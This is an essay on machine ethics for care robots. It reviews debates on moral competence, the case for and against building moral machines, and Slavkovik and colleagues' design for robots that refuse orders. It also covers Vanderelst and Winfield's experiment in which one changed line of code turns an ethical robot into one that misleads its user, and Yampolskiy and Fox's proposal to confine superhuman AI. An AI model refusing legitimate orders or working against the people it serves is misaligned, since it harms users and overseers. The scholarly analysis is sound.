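In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), Amanda Sharkey of the University of Sheffield reviewed several attempts at ethical machines, including Winfield's hole-avoiding robots and the Andersons' medication robot. Each worked only in a narrow situation. She compared them with Bertram Malle's list of requirements for moral competence: a moral vocabulary, a system of norms, moral thought and feeling, moral decision-making, and the ability to discuss moral judgements. She found no artificial system that came close to meeting these requirements.

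She also thinks robots are unlikely to become competent soon. One of her reasons comes from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the biology of mammals. Mammals feel anxious when they or their young are in danger, and feel pleasure when their young are safe. A robot has no living body, so on this view it cannot care about itself, let alone anyone else.

Sharkey would keep robots out of roles that require moral competence, though not out of everything with ethical effects. She thinks a decision requires moral competence when the situation is ambiguous, there is no single correct answer, and the decision-maker has to understand the people involved. Deciding when to praise a child, what an old person may do, or whether to stop serving a drinker requires it, but paying out the right amount from a cash machine does not. She also rejects the idea that engineers should discover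 a robot's moral limits by building and testing it, since nobody needs to leave children with a robot nanny for long periods to find out that it harms them.

Part of this argument is out of date, because language models now have a moral vocabulary, and in Google DeepMind's tests their judgments about which instructions were undesirable usually matched people's. There is still no good evidence that they care about anyone. How much that matters depends on the robot's role. A robot can fetch help without caring about anyone, but a child who spends her days with a robot may need someone who cares about her.

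Sharkey's criterion is also hard to apply to a care robot, because the robot's situation can change within seconds. For example, a robot doing a simple task, such as bringing a woman a cup of tea, may find her on the floor.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects to moral machines on other grounds. According to *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin's (2023) reply to him, Sparrow thinks ethics is more personal, and in many ways more subjective, than the field generally acknowledges. If so, the woman may reasonably care whether a nurse or a robot decides about her, even if both would make the same decision.

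### The reasons for building moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins found no good reason to build robots that reason about ethics without human input when making a decision. They proposed a moratorium on selling robots claimed to have this ability. Eight machine ethicists and commentators replied separately in the paper by Poulsen and colleagues. They often disagreed with one another, but all considered the research worthwhile.

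Some machine ethicists say moral machines are inevitable because robots already work in hospitals, homes and armies. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in a morally charged setting without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and advises the operator, who makes the decision. Fabio Fossa objects that Corti leaves the decision to a person only because it automates just part of the job. He argues that if a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task passes that judgement to the machine. This is convincing, but people can still choose how much of a task to automate. For example, a care company can have a nurse on call at night or leave the robot alone with the person in its care.

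Another reason to have robots make ethical decisions is to prevent harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that lift doors have sensors and lawnmowers have guards to make them safe, without any moral reasoning. They say engineers who want to prevent harm should call their robots "safe" rather than "moral", because "moral" invites people to believe that the robot cares about them. Fossa's counterexample is a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. A robot that keeps feeding her without hurting her is physically safe, but it may be wronging her.

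The example shows that ethics is more than safety, but the robot may not need to reason about ethics, because engineers could give it a fixed rule never to feed someone who refuses. Alejandro Rosas argued similarly in his reply that as long as a robot's job is limited, its programmers can do the moral reasoning, and the robot only has to establish the facts and follow their rules.

Defenders also argue that if a robot is so complex that its designers cannot predict what it will do, it needs moral competence to govern itself. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict the robot's surroundings instead. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, may not know its next move, but this is harmless because all it can do is play Go. Erica Neely replied that designers cannot confine a general-purpose machine in this way. The Andersons replied that their learned principles can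 ideally guide a robot even in unanticipated situations, although the case of the patient with HIV showed that a principle cannot cover a consideration nobody has coded. Winfield rejected the argument from complexity altogether because the real world makes every robot somewhat unpredictable.

On public trust, van Wynsberghe and Robbins asked whether people are supposed to trust the algorithm, its designer or the development process. They also found it inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and then ask people to trust it. Neely answered that we trust other people because of how they behave most of the time, even though they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. Winfield doubted that moral reasoning would increase trust and said that only field trials could settle the question. He thought explanations would help more. For example, an old woman should be able to ask her robot,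 "what would you do if I fell down?", and come to trust it if it keeps behaving as she expects.

Moral machines might also refuse to let people misuse them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car detects alcohol on her breath and won't start. Adam Poulsen replied that he would never give such a device the power to make ethical decisions. Neely considered misuse a poor reason for building moral machines, since people can misuse almost anything. She thought the right response depends largely on a robot's purpose. If an old man asks for a fourth glass of wine, a robot he has agreed to have look after his health should probably refuse, but one that only fetches and carries for him should bring it. Even the care robot might reasonably bring the wine if he were dying.

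Some people hope that robots will reason about ethics better than we do, because they are impartial and never get tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that there is no agreed standard of moral truth to measure robots against, that moral judgement may require emotions, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Poulsen compared the last worry to Socrates's complaint that writing would make people forgetful. The Andersons still think machines could do better than most people, because machines have not evolved to favour themselves and their own group. This argument is weaker for robots guided by language models, which learn from what people have written. Winfield did not think existing ethical robots were better than people in any sense, and cited his own robot, which dithered between two proxy humans.

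The remaining reason is that building moral machines could teach us about human morality. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this, because people mostly don't reason by applying ethical theories. Winfield replied that researchers can learn things from even simple models that they cannot easily learn from human subjects, and Sharkey agrees that trying to program ethics is likely to improve our understanding of it. This is probably the strongest reason, but it supports laboratory research, not commercial products.

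Winfield also called the moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially. Formosa and Ryan reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Making Moral Machines* and concluded that there are strong reasons to continue developing these robots responsibly. A moratorium would now be difficult to enforce. It would apply to robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", so a company could avoid it by not making that claim, even if it sold a robot whose language model follows a constitution.

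### Robots as tools

In 2011, a group of British researchers drew up five principles of robotics, under which robots are tools and manufactured products, and people are responsible for what robots do. Designers should make robots safe and secure, make them comply with the law as far as practicable, and not use their appearance to deceive vulnerable people. It should also be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) cites these principles and calls robots tools, "albeit very special tools".

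Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist and one of the group, had already argued that robots should continue to serve people and that designers should avoid making them moral agents. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, her argument assumes that people will own robots and therefore be responsible for what the robots can do.

Sharkey supports this view with an example from the philosopher Deborah Johnson. A landmine explodes far from the people who designed and laid it, but they are still responsible. If a more sophisticated mine assessed the situation before exploding, people would still have helped develop the rules it used to decide.

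Under the tool view, some person is responsible, but the view doesn't identify which one. If the care robot leaves the woman on the floor, the fault may lie with the company that trained its language model, the company that built the robot, the care provider, or a relative who changed its settings. This is a good reason to name a responsible person before the robot enters the house. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* challenges the common view that robots cannot be responsible in the way people are. But even if a robot could be blamed, the woman would still need a person or company to compensate her.

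Robin Murphy and David Woods rewrote Asimov's Laws along similar lines. Langman, Capicotto and colleagues (2021), in *Roboethics principles and policies in Europe and North America*, report their objections that Asimov's Laws make robots solely responsible for human safety and do not explain how a robot should interpret orders. In outline, their three laws of responsible robotics are:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
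2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it hands over control smoothly and the first two laws allow it.

The first law applies to people. The second lets a care robot take medical instructions from a nurse but not from a visitor, though someone still has to define what is appropriate. The third requires engineers to design the handover of control. Uber's test car would not have met this requirement, because it alerted its operator only a fifth of a second before the impact.

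Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, also want to replace much of machine ethics, but their subject is AI of roughly human ability or above. They complain that most papers in the field only debate which school of ethics to program. They want machines that are stable and safe, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than machines that deliberate about right and wrong and reach uncertain conclusions.

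They don't think rules can control a machine that is clever enough to get around them. As a temporary measure, they would confine it and ask it only questions whose answers could do little harm. For example, a scientist who has devised two possible cures for cancer could ask which to test first. A bad answer would waste three years, but the machine could not hide anything in a cure it had not designed.

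The proposal's long-term aim is to build machines whose goals reflect all human values together, and which keep those goals as they improve themselves. A machine that maximised happiness alone might wire electrodes into people's brains. "Safety" here covers far more than physical safeguards such as a lawnmower guard, and someone would still have to specify what people value. For a care robot, the proposal to favour properties that engineers can prove is more useful.

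### The same robot with different goals

Vanderelst and Winfield showed how easily someone could turn an ethical robot against the person it is supposed to help. They imagined a robot that can see through cups helping a woman play a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. In their laboratory version, two NAO robots stood in an arena with two marked spots that served as buttons, one right and one wrong. One robot played the human and the other her assistant, and only the assistant knew which button was right.

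The assistant predicted and scored outcomes much as in the researchers' Asimov experiments, except that the wrong button replaced the danger. It could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button. It assumed that the proxy human would go wherever it pointed. A robot that ended up at the wrong button scored about 0.08, and a robot far from that button scored nearly 1.

The researchers then changed the single line of code that determined whose score counted.

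| Version | What the assistant maximised | If the proxy headed for the right button | If the proxy headed for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The proxy's score | Did nothing | Pointed to the right button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself | Went to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the proxy's score | Pointed to the wrong button | Did nothing |

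In the aggressive version, the minus sign reverses the order of the scores but does not change how the assistant makes predictions. Because −0.08 is greater than −1, the assistant prefers the outcome in which the proxy loses, even though the assistant gains nothing from it.

The published results cover only three runs of each case, but that is enough to show that the change is possible. People can misuse any machine, but an ethical robot is a special case because it contains a model of what someone wants and how she will respond, which can be used to mislead her. Other methods in machine ethics can also be misused. A robot that can calculate a person's empowerment could be programmed to reduce it.

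Vanderelst and Winfield considered making each robot check its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check failed. They thought this was unlikely to deter a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that preventing it requires regulation backed by law.

Their results suggest that different people should control different settings. The woman should be able to decide whether the robot mentions her medicine in front of visitors, but her daughter should not be able to make it report private conversations without her mother's knowledge. The line of code that determines whose interests count needs stronger protection, so nobody should be able to change it alone or without leaving a record.

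The manufacturer can enforce these limits, but it also needs supervision because it might profit from the competitive version, for instance by selling a robot that recommends whichever products earn the company a commission. Formal verification would catch an accidental minus sign, but a dishonest company could verify its robot against a specification that allows the competitive behavior.

### When a robot should refuse

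Even if people set all of a robot's goals, the robot still makes choices that affect the people near it, and obeying every order is one of those choices. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always does what it is told may be unsafe. In one of their examples, a blind person orders a robot guide dog to cross at a green light while a driver is running the red light. The robot should refuse, and it has no time to consult anyone.

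In the proposed design, the robot checks whether an order is feasible, then whether it is safe, whether it breaks a legal or ethical norm, and whether it is efficient. To save time, it would run these checks only when something suggests a problem, such as a low battery or an interrupted task. If it refuses, it must give its reasons. In some cases the user can then override the refusal by proving that she has the authority and accepting liability for the result.

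| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish between the user and bystanders because bystanders have not agreed to the risk. This distinction is sensible, but the rule for unethical orders ignores it. In another of their examples, a user tells an assistant to send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing private information such as passwords. According to the table, the user could insist by accepting liability, even though the victims have not agreed to the risk either.

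The guide dog doesn't fit the table either. According to the table, the owner could override the dog when he himself is in danger, but the paper also lists this example among the cases where the user should have no choice. An override makes more sense when the user has the same information as the robot, but the blind owner cannot see the car.

According to the table, the woman on the floor would make the final decision. If she ordered the robot not to call anyone, it would object that she might have broken her hip, but it would obey if she insisted. This is fair to her only if she understands the warning, which she may not if she has hit her head. The robot would still need a way to tell whether she understands. Slavkovik and colleagues offer a position paper, without experiments.

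People would still make many of the ethical decisions in such a design, but in advance. A nurse on the telephone can ask the woman questions and respond to what she says. The people who write the robot's rules have more time to think and consult others, but they can only imagine the situation they are deciding about. Keeping the nurse involved is therefore most valuable when a case is ambiguous and can wait a minute or two. The guide dog's owner can't wait that long and has to rely on a decision somebody made months earlier.

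### What law and standards require

Poulsen and colleagues distinguish between the ethics of the people who develop and use robots and the ethics of robots' own behaviour. They place the British principles and the existing technical standards in the first category. The main rules in December 2026 also belong there, although some of them require the machine to behave in particular ways.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks and show that the machine complies with the regulation. If a machine's behaviour can evolve after it leaves the factory, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators what it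 is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

ISO 10218:2025 is an international safety standard for industrial robots and the workplaces that use them. Much of it covers behaviour that an inspector can measure, such as how a robot stops and how hard it may press against a worker. It also calls for a risk assessment. It does not apply to a care robot in a private house. ISO has a separate safety standard for personal care robots.

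BS 8611, a British guide to robot ethics, is mainly about the design process. It advises designers to look for ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, and to reduce the risks as they would with physical hazards. It is guidance, so designers do not have to follow it unless a contract or another rule requires it.

IEEE 7000, a standard from an international engineering association, also describes a process, in which developers identify the values of the people a system affects, turn them into requirements, and trace those requirements through the design. This resembles the early stages of writing SLEEC rules. Another standard in the series, IEEE 7001, is closer to a requirement on behaviour, because it defines levels of transparency that an assessor can test.

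None of these documents requires a robot to reason about ethics. A manufacturer can meet the behavioural requirements with fixed limits and simple explanations, and can follow the design processes without concluding that its robot needs moral reasoning. The Machinery Regulation mainly covers dangers that the machine itself creates, so a robot that drove past the woman on the kitchen floor would probably comply with it if the robot hadn't caused her fall.
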